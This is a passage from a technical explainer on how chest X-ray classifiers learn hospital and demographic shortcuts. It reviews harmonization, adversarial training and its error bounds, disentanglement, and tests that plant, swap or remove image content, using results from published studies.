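The risk of erasing signs of disease is greatest when each class comes from its own source. Suppose healthy lungs have an average grey value of 100 in the negative collection. The scanner used for the positive collection adds 20 and the disease adds 10, so the positives average 130. Matching the averages of the two collections subtracts 30 from every positive image, which removes the disease's 10 along with the scanner's 20. A healthy patient imaged on that scanner would end up at 90 instead of 100. The developer can measure the scanner's effect separately only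 by imaging healthy patients or a phantom on both scanners, and a dataset this confounded has no healthy patients from the second scanner.

Harmonizing each class's source separately can also create a new shortcut. If a developer redraws only the positive images, or uses a different network for each collection, any trace of the redrawing reveals the label. The synthetic images that Zhang and colleagues tested suggest how strong such a trace can be. Their generator, trained on MIMIC-CXR, produced realistic-looking normal radiographs, yet the contrast detective separated them from real normal images in the same dataset with an AUC of 0.05, equivalent to 0.95 with the scores reversed.

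Passing every image through the same procedure avoids this mark, though a single network can still process images from two scanners differently. Developers can check for remaining differences by training a new network to identify the source of each harmonized image. Kim and colleagues instead plotted their classifier's features and saw no separate cluster for any site after the band adjustment. This check is weaker because a classifier trained to detect tuberculosis may ignore differences that a source classifier would easily detect.

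## Training features that do not reveal the hospital

Unlike harmonization, which edits the radiograph, domain-adversarial training leaves the image unchanged and penalizes the network for learning features from which a second network can predict the hospital. The developer needs to know which hospital each training image came from, but not which details identify it, so the method could in principle suppress lead letters, tone curves and sharpness together. When the hospitals have different disease rates, however, hiding the hospital reduces accuracy, and a developer can calculate the minimum reduction before training.

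### A feature extractor with two heads

The feature extractor computes a radiograph's features. A disease head turns them into a score for pneumonia, and a hospital head uses them to predict where the image came from. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the objective as a difference between two cross-entropy losses. For hospitals it is

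objective = disease loss − λ × hospital loss

Each training step runs as follows:

1. The extractor computes the features of a batch of images, and both heads make their predictions.
2. Each head adjusts its own weights to lower its own loss.
3. The program calculates how the extractor would have to change to lower each loss.
4. The extractor moves in the direction that lowers the disease loss and against the direction that lowers the hospital loss, with λ as the weight on the hospital part.

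A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the hospital head performs the last step. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

The value of λ determines how much diagnostic accuracy can be lost to hide the hospital. In the earlier two-hospital example, the disease loss was 0.411 for a network that used the lead letter and 0.500 for one that ignored it. The hospital head's loss is 0 if the features contain the letter, and log 2 (about 0.693) if they contain nothing about the hospital. The objective is therefore 0.411 with the letter and 0.500 − 0.693λ without it, so dropping the letter lowers the objective once λ exceeds about 0.13. With a much larger λ, dropping genuine signs of pneumonia can also lower the objective, because they too are more common at Hospital A.

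### The cost when disease rates differ

Suppose the training succeeds completely, and the features have the same distribution at both hospitals. The classifier then flags the same share *r* of patients at each. At a hospital where a share π of patients has the disease, *r* − π equals the share of false alarms minus the share of missed cases, so the error rate is at least |*r* − π|. Adding the two hospitals gives

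error at A + error at B ≥ |*r* − π_A| + |*r* − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|

Pneumonia labels appear on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs and 1.2% of NIH's, so a classifier whose features do not reveal the hospital must have error rates at the two hospitals that add up to at least 33 percentage points. A program that never diagnosed pneumonia would have error rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, which total 35.4 points. A classifier with hospital-free features could therefore lower that total by at most 2.4 points. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) concludes that, for demographic groups, at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in their label rates, which here would be 16.5%.

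This bound applies to yes/no decisions made with one threshold for both hospitals, not to the AUC within each hospital. If each patient's score were converted to a percentile within their hospital, the scores would have the same distribution at both hospitals and still rank each hospital's patients as well as before. But the network would have to recognise the hospital to calculate the percentile, and the same percentile would correspond to very different risks at the two hospitals.

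Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general bound, which *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) writes out. In the terms used here it is

error at A + error at B ≥ ½(*d*_labels − *d*_features)²

where *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It applies when the features differ between the hospitals no more than the labels do. For the two pneumonia rates and identical features it guarantees a total error of no more than 0.08, much weaker than the 0.33 above. Its advantage is that it also covers features that still differ a little, and the guaranteed error grows as they become more alike.

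Under worst-case confounding, the hospital label matches the disease label, so the disease and hospital heads have the same task. If both heads are optimal, their losses are equal and the objective becomes (1 − λ) × disease loss. Minimizing it favors keeping all features that separate the two sources when λ is below 1 and erasing them all when λ is above 1. No value of λ therefore removes the hospital markers while keeping the signs of pneumonia.

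### Aligning within each class, or balancing first

One response is to compare the hospitals separately within each diagnosis. The hospital head is trained to distinguish Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients from NIH's, and Mount Sinai's healthy patients from NIH's. The features can then reflect the higher rate of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, so a perfect classifier incurs no penalty. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach and calls ordinary alignment "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ.

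Class-conditional alignment assumes that a label means the same thing and that the disease looks the same at both hospitals. The first assumption failed for the 2018 pneumonia data, because Mount Sinai's labelling rule was more liberal than NIH's. If one hospital's patients are also sicker, alignment pushes the extractor to discard signs of severity. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, warn that aligning all patients with the same label may suppress variation that matters for the diagnosis.

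Developers can instead balance the disease rates before they align anything, as *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) suggests for demographic groups. A common method weights each image by the overall share of its label divided by that label's share at its hospital. In the hypothetical example, a positive image from Hospital A gets a weight of 0.20/0.36 = 0.56 and one from Hospital B gets 0.20/0.04 = 5. Hospital A's 360 positives and Hospital B's 40 then have the same total weight of 200, and the letter no longer predicts pneumonia. However, only 40 patients represent all of Hospital B's pneumonia, and each has nine times the influence of a pneumonia patient at Hospital A.

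Matching features between hospitals can fail even when their disease rates are equal, if one hospital has no labels. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which half the examples in each of two domains are positive, and a simple rule classifies both domains perfectly. A transformation then makes the two sets of features coincide by laying the positives of each domain over the negatives of the other. Any classifier's error rates on the two domains now add up to 100%, so a classifier that is always right on one domain is always wrong on the other. Labels from both hospitals guard against this, because the mix-up would increase the disease loss.

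Neither within-class alignment nor reweighting works on a dataset with worst-case confounding, where each class comes from a single hospital. Alignment needs images of the same class from at least two hospitals, and reweighting cannot balance a group that has no images.

### Hiding the view from the pneumonia score

Janizek, Erion, DeGrave and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, applied the idea to the view (AP or PA) instead of the hospital. They trained on frontal CheXpert images and tested on MIMIC-CXR. In the CheXpert training data, pneumonia was more common in PA images (3.9%) than in AP images (2.1%). This is the opposite of the usual pattern, so a classifier that relied on the view would probably fail elsewhere.

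Their second network, the adversary, received only the finished pneumonia score and had to predict the view from it. It trained on the whole dataset between single-batch updates of the classifier, which kept it close to its best. The team used λ = 1 and ran everything three times. It compared the method with three older ones:

| Method | AUC, CheXpert (internal) | AUC, MIMIC-CXR (external) |
|---|---|---|
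| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input, set to its average for testing | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting AP images until the rates match | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training cut the generalization gap from 0.088 to 0.008, mostly by lowering the internal score, though the external score also rose by 0.036. That gain is about twice the standard deviation of the standard model's three runs, so it is encouraging but not firmly established. The conditions were also favourable, because with disease rates only 1.8 points apart, hiding the view need not lower performance much. Matching the rates did badly, possibly because it meant deleting 77,117 images, 35% of the training set.

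The adversary can also measure what a finished classifier relies on. Janizek and colleagues built four training sets of 20,000 images, each with pneumonia in 5% of images, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the views. They then trained a network to predict the view from each classifier's pneumonia score. Even a perfect classifier would reveal the view slightly, because more of its positives would come from one view. The third column shows how well a perfect classifier's score would predict the view, calculated with the formula for ranking by source.

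| Ratio of pneumonia rates, PA to AP | View predicted from the score, AUC | Same, for a perfect classifier | Pneumonia AUC at MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.651 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.756 | 0.517 | 0.624 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.918 | 0.541 | 0.585 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.944 | 0.549 | 0.575 |

Even with a two-to-one imbalance, the pneumonia score contained far more information about the view than the disease could explain, and external performance fell with each increase in the imbalance. By contrast, a network could predict the patient's sex almost perfectly from the radiographs, but not from a standard classifier's pneumonia score, as expected when pneumonia is about equally common in men and women.

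After adversarial training, the score no longer revealed the view, but the last layer of features still separated AP from PA images. The classifier may have stopped using the view, or it may have used the view to cancel the view's effect on the score, as a percentile score would. The team also tried hiding the patient's age, but this didn't improve external performance (0.695, compared with 0.703 for standard training).

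### Hiding the source of COVID-19 images

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, penalized features that revealed an image's source. They trained on COVIDx, which combines five collections, to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other pneumonias, and tested externally on 31,530 radiographs from a Chinese consortium. They kept a pretrained network frozen and trained a small extractor and two heads on its features. During training, they lowered the penalty's weight, λ, from 10 to 1, so that hiding the source dominated at first and the diagnosis mattered more later.

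With one set of features, standard training gave an average accuracy of 34% on the Chinese images, compared with 33% for guessing among three classes. The adversarial method raised the external AUC by up to 0.13 and did better than lung masking and histogram equalization. Those two steps left much of the source signal in place, lowering the AUC for source identification only from 0.95 to 0.84 with features from a network trained on everyday photographs.

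It is surprising that the method worked at all here. Every normal image and all but 28 of the 6,040 other pneumonias came from one collection, which had no COVID-19, while three of the others contained only COVID-19. Features that completely hid the source therefore could not have detected COVID-19. The gain must come from hiding the source only partly, or from better separating normal lungs from other pneumonias, which also counts in the averaged AUC.

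### Splitting the features in two

Müller and Berens compared adversarial training with feature disentanglement in a narrower sense. The extractor produces two short lists of features, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the confounder, the property that the developer wants to keep out of the diagnosis. Each list feeds its own head, and training adds a penalty for any statistical dependence between them:

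objective = average of the two heads' losses + λ × dependence(*z*₁, *z*₂)

The confounder's head is now trained to predict the confounder accurately, because a separate part of the features holds that information. Distance correlation measures the dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂ by comparing all pairs of images in a batch to see whether pairs that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. Mutual information is another measure of dependence, but estimating it requires an additional network.

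The chest X-ray experiment used CheXpert, with fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) as the disease and sex as the confounder. In training, 95% of the images showed either men with an effusion or women without one. The researchers then tested on images where sex and effusion were unrelated and on images where the link was reversed. To check whether the disease features still contained information about sex, they predicted each patient's sex from the 30 patients with the most similar features, where guessing would be right half the time.

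| Method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Sex predicted correctly | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
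| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Rebalancing the data by repeating images from the rare groups produced most of the improvement. The error bound may explain why distance correlation needed this step. In the skewed training data, 95% of the men and 5% of the women had an effusion, so features that hid sex completely would have caused at least 90 points of error. After rebalancing, the distance correlation penalty no longer conflicted with the diagnosis.

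Mutual information did well without rebalancing, but it can't have hidden sex completely in the skewed data. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, a forerunner of the benchmark, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 0.938 for this method on new images with the same skew. A score independent of sex could have reached at most about 0.60 on those images. On data with the skew reversed, they measured AUCs of 0.877 for mutual information, 0.798 for rebalancing, 0.674 for adversarial training and 0.458 for standard training.

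Rebalancing nearly solved the problem here, although weighted sampling made matters worse for Janizek and colleagues. Their imbalance was mild, so they had less to gain, and their positives were rare, so they depended on fewer patients. All these methods also need a label for each confounder, which is simpler for sex, a single recorded property, than for the many ways in which hospitals differ.

### Borrowing features from another disease

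Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained without a hospital head. They reasoned that a network can't learn a shortcut from a task in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. They wanted to detect heart failure in 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They skewed the training data so that an attribute such as age predicted heart failure perfectly, with every heart failure patient at least 63 years old and every other patient younger. The test data had no such link.

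Their network first learned the 14 labels of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then pneumonia in the respiratory failure patients, where they assumed no strong link with the shortcut. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. In another experiment, they blurred the images of patients with and without heart failure by slightly different amounts, as different image processing might. The AUCs for heart failure were:

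| Training | Age skewed | Sex skewed | Body mass index skewed | Easily detected blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on the skewed data | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Public datasets first, then all layers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Public datasets first, then last layer only | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Public datasets, pneumonia, then last layer only | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

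This is a clear improvement where adversarial training would erase the disease. However, the test for age, sex and body mass index had only 111 patients, and the interval for 0.84 runs from 0.73 to 0.92. The protection was also partial. When sex was skewed, the heart failure score still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92. A network trained without the blur shortcut scored 0.82, well above the 0.69 in the table. For a fainter difference in blur, the full procedure reached 0.82.

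For a hospital shortcut, the developer would need a related disease that is about equally common at each hospital. When Jabbour and colleagues also linked the blur strongly to pneumonia, most of the benefit disappeared for the two more easily detected blurs. The frozen features may also already reveal the source, as the foundation models' features did.

### Why a failed hospital head proves little

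A hospital head may do no better than guessing because it is too weak, even if the features reveal the hospital. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1, and they agree on every image from Hospital A and disagree on every image from Hospital B. Neither feature alone helps predict the hospital, and a head that only weights and adds them can't get its loss below 0.693, the value for guessing, whereas a head that multiplies them can identify the hospital every time.

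The head can also lag behind the extractor. If the extractor swaps the patterns that stand for the two hospitals, the old head gets every image wrong and its loss is very high, but the features still reveal the hospital as well as before. After every pass through the data, Trivedi and colleagues retrained their source head until it stopped improving, which made their results vary less between runs.

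A fairer test is to train a new, preferably more flexible head on the frozen features and score it on new patients. Sun and colleagues did this for demographic traits, using four disease tasks on CheXpert. They compared standard and domain-adversarial training with their own method, which penalizes correlations between disease features and demographic features within each disease class. Their method also pulls together the features of patients from different groups who have the same label and similar images.

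| Training | Disease AUC | Sex predicted | Age group predicted | Ethnicity predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.838 | 86.22% | 72.32% | 62.00% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.818 | 85.95% | 70.94% | 61.94% |
| Correlation penalty within each class | 0.834 | 82.50% | 69.43% | 59.35% |

Domain-adversarial training lowered AUC by 0.020 and removed almost none of the information. The new method removed more and lowered AUC by less, but a newly trained network could still predict the sex of more than four in five patients correctly. Sun and colleagues did not test either method on images from another hospital.

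Even a newly trained head can only test whether the features reveal the hospitals in the developer's data. Features that do not distinguish Boston from Stanford may still reveal a third hospital with a different scanner.

### Five corrections on outside datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested such methods on outside data more extensively than the other studies, though the shortcuts they addressed were age, race and sex, not the hospital. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, using standard training and five corrections: resampling, a method that focuses on the worst-served group, domain-adversarial training, its class-conditional version, and averaging the network's weights over time. They then tested the models on images from CheXpert, NIH, SIIM, PadChest and the Vietnamese VinDr collection. An earlier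 workshop paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*, refers to five external hospitals, but the 2024 study lists both NIH and SIIM under Bethesda, Maryland, so those two may not be separate hospitals.

The corrections could shrink the differences in error rates between groups on new MIMIC-CXR images with little loss of AUC, but this improvement often didn't carry over to images from outside that dataset. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait, models with smaller differences on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger ones on outside images, and in three more the differences on the two sets of images were only weakly positively correlated. In all 16, a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR went with a high AUC on outside images.

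Yang and colleagues trained a new probe to predict the demographic trait from each model's features, and picked the models for which it was least accurate. These models had smaller differences between groups on outside data than models picked for their small differences on MIMIC-CXR. Of the training methods, domain-adversarial training had the smallest average differences on outside data. This seems to conflict with the result of Sun and colleagues, though tuning may explain why, since Yang and colleagues tried 12 settings for each combination of method, disease and trait. For the label "No Finding", they also found that models with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, which AUC doesn't measure. The same score was therefore a less reliable guide to risk for some patients than for others.

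## Testing a classifier by planting, swapping and removing image content

Training a new head to identify the hospital can show that a classifier's features contain that information, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers change only one part of the image and measure the change in the disease score. This test has several versions, and a classifier can pass one and fail another. Researchers can plant an artificial marker, swap real markers between patients, or blank out the lungs and see whether the classifier still finds disease.

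### Planting a marker

A planted-marker test of a repair has three steps:

1. Add an artificial marker to a chosen share of the training images in one class, and to few or none in the other.
2. Train one classifier with the repair and one without it.
3. Test both on the same new patients under three conditions: with the marker on the same class as in training (aligned), with no marker (absent), and with the marker on the opposite class (reversed).

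Suppose the marker is on 90% of positive images and 10% of negative ones. By the formula for ranking by source, a network that uses only the marker has an AUC of 0.90 in the aligned test, 0.50 when the marker is absent and 0.10 when it is reversed. Its AUC therefore falls by 0.80 from the aligned test to the reversed one. A network that does not use the marker has the same AUC in all three tests.

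A reversed test can reveal a dependence that milder tests miss. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, standard training seemed to perform reasonably well until they reversed the link between sex and effusion.

The share of marked images also affects the result. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) put a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels on 90% of the sick patients' images in a public pneumonia dataset, and on a few healthy patients' images. A network that relies only on the dot will misclassify the unmarked sick patients and the marked healthy ones, so it can gain some accuracy by detecting disease. If every sick patient's image and no healthy patient's image had the dot, the test would reproduce worst-case confounding, under which reweighting and adversarial training can't work.

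### A worked example with triangles and circles

Bassi and colleagues planted geometric shapes in the background of COVID-19 radiographs. A triangle indicated COVID-19 and a circle indicated another pneumonia. In the reversed test, each shape indicated the wrong class. The table gives average F1 scores on images from other hospitals, and its last column gives the scores of networks trained and tested without shapes.

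| Method | Aligned | Absent | Reversed | No shapes in training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 | 0.546 |
| Lung segmentation, then classifier | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.645 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.773 |
| Penalty on background gradients | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.550 |
| Attention-gated network | 0.943 | 0.386 | 0.047 | 0.356 |
| Vision transformer | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.327 | 0.460 |

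The standard classifier and ISNet, which learns to ignore the background, had identical aligned scores. Only the other two conditions showed that the standard classifier depended on the shapes and ISNet didn't. The attention-gated network had the best aligned score and the worst reversed score, although it is designed to focus on relevant regions.

A classifier must score adequately on both the aligned and reversed tests, as well as show little fall between them, because one that gives every patient the same diagnosis would show no fall. With the gradient penalty, the score fell by only 0.038, but scores were low throughout.

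The two methods that passed had removed or suppressed the background, where the shapes were, so their success doesn't show that they would resist a difference in sharpness or contrast inside the lungs.

### Counting changed decisions

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, counted decisions instead of comparing AUCs. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs by bone age and put the hospital tag "MGH" on the images of children before puberty. They then took images without the tag that the network had assigned to another age group, added the tag, and measured

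spurious score = images that switch to the tagged class / all images tested

A network counted as dependent on the tag if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and every artificial signal tested.

Checking whether an edit changes the classifier's decision gives a result that is easy to interpret, but it misses changes in the output that leave the decision the same. For example, the COVID-19 classifier of DeGrave and colleagues kept its diagnosis after a marker swap that greatly lowered the predicted odds. A developer should therefore also report the change in log odds.

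Adebayo and colleagues used these networks to test whether explanation methods would reveal the tag to someone who didn't know about it. They tried heatmaps, a method that measures the influence of a user-chosen concept, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. Heatmaps and the concept method could detect a visible tag if the user already suspected it, but they were worse at detecting a blurred background. None of the methods reliably revealed an unknown signal. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network depended on a signal it didn't use.

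The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use. Participants who hadn't been warned about possible artificial signals couldn't detect the classifier's dependence on them with any method. For those who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only when the signals were visible. A few clean-looking heatmaps are therefore poor evidence that a repair worked.

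The classifier *Attri-Net* (2024) produces a picture of what it associates with each finding. Its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" only to CheXpert images labelled with an enlarged heart. The text appeared clearly in the picture for that finding but also, unexpectedly, appeared faintly in the one for fluid in the lungs. The two conditions often occur together, so the marker also helped to predict fluid in the lungs. A planted-marker test should therefore cover every finding the classifier predicts.

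### Swapping real markers

An artificial tag may not resemble a lead letter, so a developer can instead exchange real markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did. To test a repair, the developer would:

1. Choose pairs of images from different hospitals and exchange the patches that contain the markers.
2. Run the edited images through the whole repair and the classifier, and record the change in log odds.
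3. Compare this with the effect of exchanging random patches of the same size.

The markers must be swapped before any masking program runs. The classifier's output should hardly change if the program covers the new letter, so a larger change can reveal that the program missed it. Swapping markers between patients of the same hospital is a useful control. If that has as much effect as a swap between hospitals, the network is probably reacting to the letter's position or orientation, or to the edges of the pasted patch, and not to the hospital's marker style.

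Log odds are a better measure than the score because scores hardly move near 0% and 100%. Adding 5 to the log odds raises a score of 50% to 99.3%, but a score of 99.3% only to 99.995%.

Passing the test means that these markers affect the classifier's output no more than other patches do. The output may still depend on grey levels or framing that differ between hospitals, which the swap leaves unchanged.

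Some objects are too large to swap neatly. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues tested dependence on chest tubes (drains) by selecting patients instead of editing images. They trained networks on CheXpert to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), then tested them on 300 patients with the condition and 300 with neither the condition nor a drain.

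| Pneumothorax patients with a drain | AUC of a drain detector | Classifier's AUC, CheXpert | Classifier's AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The second column follows from the formula for ranking by source. The classifier's results change in the same direction but by much less, so it probably used both the drain and the lung. Training on 24,000 images instead of 4,000 barely helped, reducing the difference between the first and last rows on CheXpert from 0.104 to 0.080. Untreated cases may also be milder and harder to see, and selecting patients can't separate that effect from the drain's.

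The choice of negative images matters just as much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* found an AUC difference of only 0.028 on NIH images (0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without). Each group contained patients with and without pneumothorax, so a drain couldn't help to tell them apart within a group. A classifier could therefore depend heavily on drains and still show a small difference. The drain labels were also unreliable for patients without pneumothorax. The researchers inspected five images and found drains in three labelled "no drain".

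### Blanking the lungs

The removal test hides the part of the image that the classifier should need. If the classifier can still detect a lung disease without the lungs, it must be using something else. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran this test on chest radiographs and on photographs of the back of the eye.

For the chest images, they used 93,203 frontal radiographs from PadChest and lung outlines from a public collection called CheXmask. They kept only images whose outlines had passed an automatic quality check. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each of five versions of the images:

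- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around both lungs blacked out, which also removes most of the heart
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle around the lungs

The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, pneumonia, partial lung collapse (atelectasis), pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs (effusion). The team trained each network five times with different splits and also tested it on versions it hadn't trained on.

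The network trained on full images detected effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were blacked out, 0.47 when it was shown only the lungs, and 0.91 when it was shown the rectangle around the lungs. For each version of the images, a network trained and tested on that version detected effusion with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, the network trained on images with the rectangle around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of 0.74.

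Training a network on images without lungs measures how much the rest of the image reveals about the diagnosis. A developer needs to know how much a finished classifier can do without the lungs, which can be measured by testing the full-image network on those images.

The effusion result is weaker evidence of other clues than it appears, because lung outlines often leave out the fluid. The fluid can therefore stay visible when the lungs are blacked out and disappear when only the lungs remain. The high score with the rectangle around the lungs fits this explanation. The network trained without that rectangle is stronger evidence of other clues, but the rectangle's size can itself reveal disease. Fluid that hides the bottom of a lung may shrink the outline and therefore the rectangle. As with masked text, using an identical box on every image would avoid this problem.

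The eye experiment shows how strongly a mask can influence a network. The team used 1,345 photographs from the Chákṣu dataset to train and test networks to detect glaucoma, which doctors recognise from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, compared with 0.78 for those that saw only the disc, as we would expect if the networks relied on the disc. But when the team enlarged the masks of only one class, even slightly, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.00. The network could apparently use the size of the visible area, although disc size alone isn't a sign of glaucoma.

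#### The radiology resident's reading

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 of the chest images. For each combination of condition and version, they chose one image with a high score from the network, one with a score near the median and one with a low score. The resident practised on ten other images first.

The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found only two. Both were in images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The resident's low score supports the view that the networks used clues a doctor wouldn't. However, the score is one reader's sensitivity (6%), which can't be compared directly with an AUC. A reader who hesitates to name a disease without seeing the lungs will miss most cases, even if some images look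 more suspicious than others. The resident also found the full images difficult, partly because the team didn't say whether the view was PA or AP.

#### Performance on NIH images

The team then tested all the chest networks on 22,004 full NIH images. The average AUCs were:

| Training version | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Atelectasis | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
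| Lungs blacked out | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Rectangle blacked out | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Only lungs | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Only rectangle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The networks trained without lungs did little better than guessing, as expected if they had learned clues specific to PadChest. But every network except the first was tested on a kind of image it had never trained on, which probably lowered its score. The lung-only networks also did badly. Masking the NIH images in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

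The same difficulty affects any removal test of a finished classifier. An AUC of 0.5 without the lungs may mean the classifier depends on the lungs, or that large black areas disrupt its predictions. An AUC above 0.5 shows it can use other information, some of which may be legitimate, such as heart size or a sign of fluid. Heatmaps showed the full-image network using pacemakers as well as the heart to detect an enlarged heart. For images without lungs, the heatmaps highlighted areas near the edge that had no obvious connection to the disease.

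*RoentMod* makes the opposite change by adding synthetic disease to a real radiograph while keeping the patient's anatomy. Readers judged 93% of its images realistic. A sound classifier should give the edited image a higher score for the added disease and about the same scores for unrelated diseases. Editing images this way avoids large black areas, but an image generator may also change the texture of the image.

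### Scoring attention to the frame

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, turned heatmaps and edited lungs into numerical scores. For framing sensitivity, they added up the heatmap inside and outside the lung outline:

framing score = 1 − outside / (inside + outside)

The score is the share of the heatmap that lies inside the lungs, so a higher score is better. The formula and the results show this, although one passage of the paper describes a lower score as better.

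For appearance bias, they kept only the lungs and made three edits: blurring them to weaken texture, shuffling 16 tiles to disturb shape, and halving the brightness. They measured how much each edit lowered the output for the correct class:

appearance score = 1 − sum of squared differences between each drop and the average drop

If the drops are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.3 and the score is 0.76. If all three are equal, the score is 1.

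The team trained networks with penalties for poor performance on both measures and compared them with networks trained in the standard way. They used 20,000 images in four classes (COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity and normal) from a public collection that combines many sources.

| Network | F1, standard → new | Framing score | Appearance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.899 → 0.931 | 0.904 → 0.936 | 0.698 → 0.749 |
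| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.891 → 0.921 | 0.884 → 0.913 | 0.684 → 0.733 |
| MobileNet-v1 | 0.861 → 0.882 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.647 → 0.701 |

All three networks improved on every measure, but it's unclear how much of this reflects less reliance on shortcuts. The framing penalty applies only when more of the heatmap lies outside the lungs than inside. After standard training alone, about 90% of DenseNet's heatmap was inside the lungs, so the penalty would be zero for a typical image by that point. A network could also get a high framing score while relying on shortcuts inside the lungs.

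A more serious weakness of the appearance score is that a classifier that relies only on a marker in the corner would score a perfect 1. The marker would be missing from all three edited images, so the classifier's output would drop equally each time. The score measures balance among texture, shape and brightness, and is not very informative unless the classifier is known to use the lungs.

The F1 scores may be too high as well. To fill the smaller classes, the team made flipped, rotated or otherwise altered copies before splitting the images into training and test sets, so copies of the same radiograph could have ended up in both. The team did not test at an outside hospital.

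### Auditing a dataset before training

A dataset audit looks for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a disease classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. News coverage in August 2026 included The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as the hospital or the patient's age.

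Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the disease label. It is based on mutual information,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute *A* is known. In the earlier two-hospital example, knowing the hospital lowered the best possible loss from 0.500 to 0.411. That difference, about 0.09, is the mutual information between hospital and pneumonia. G-AUDIT rescales the value so that an attribute that determines the label has a utility of 1.

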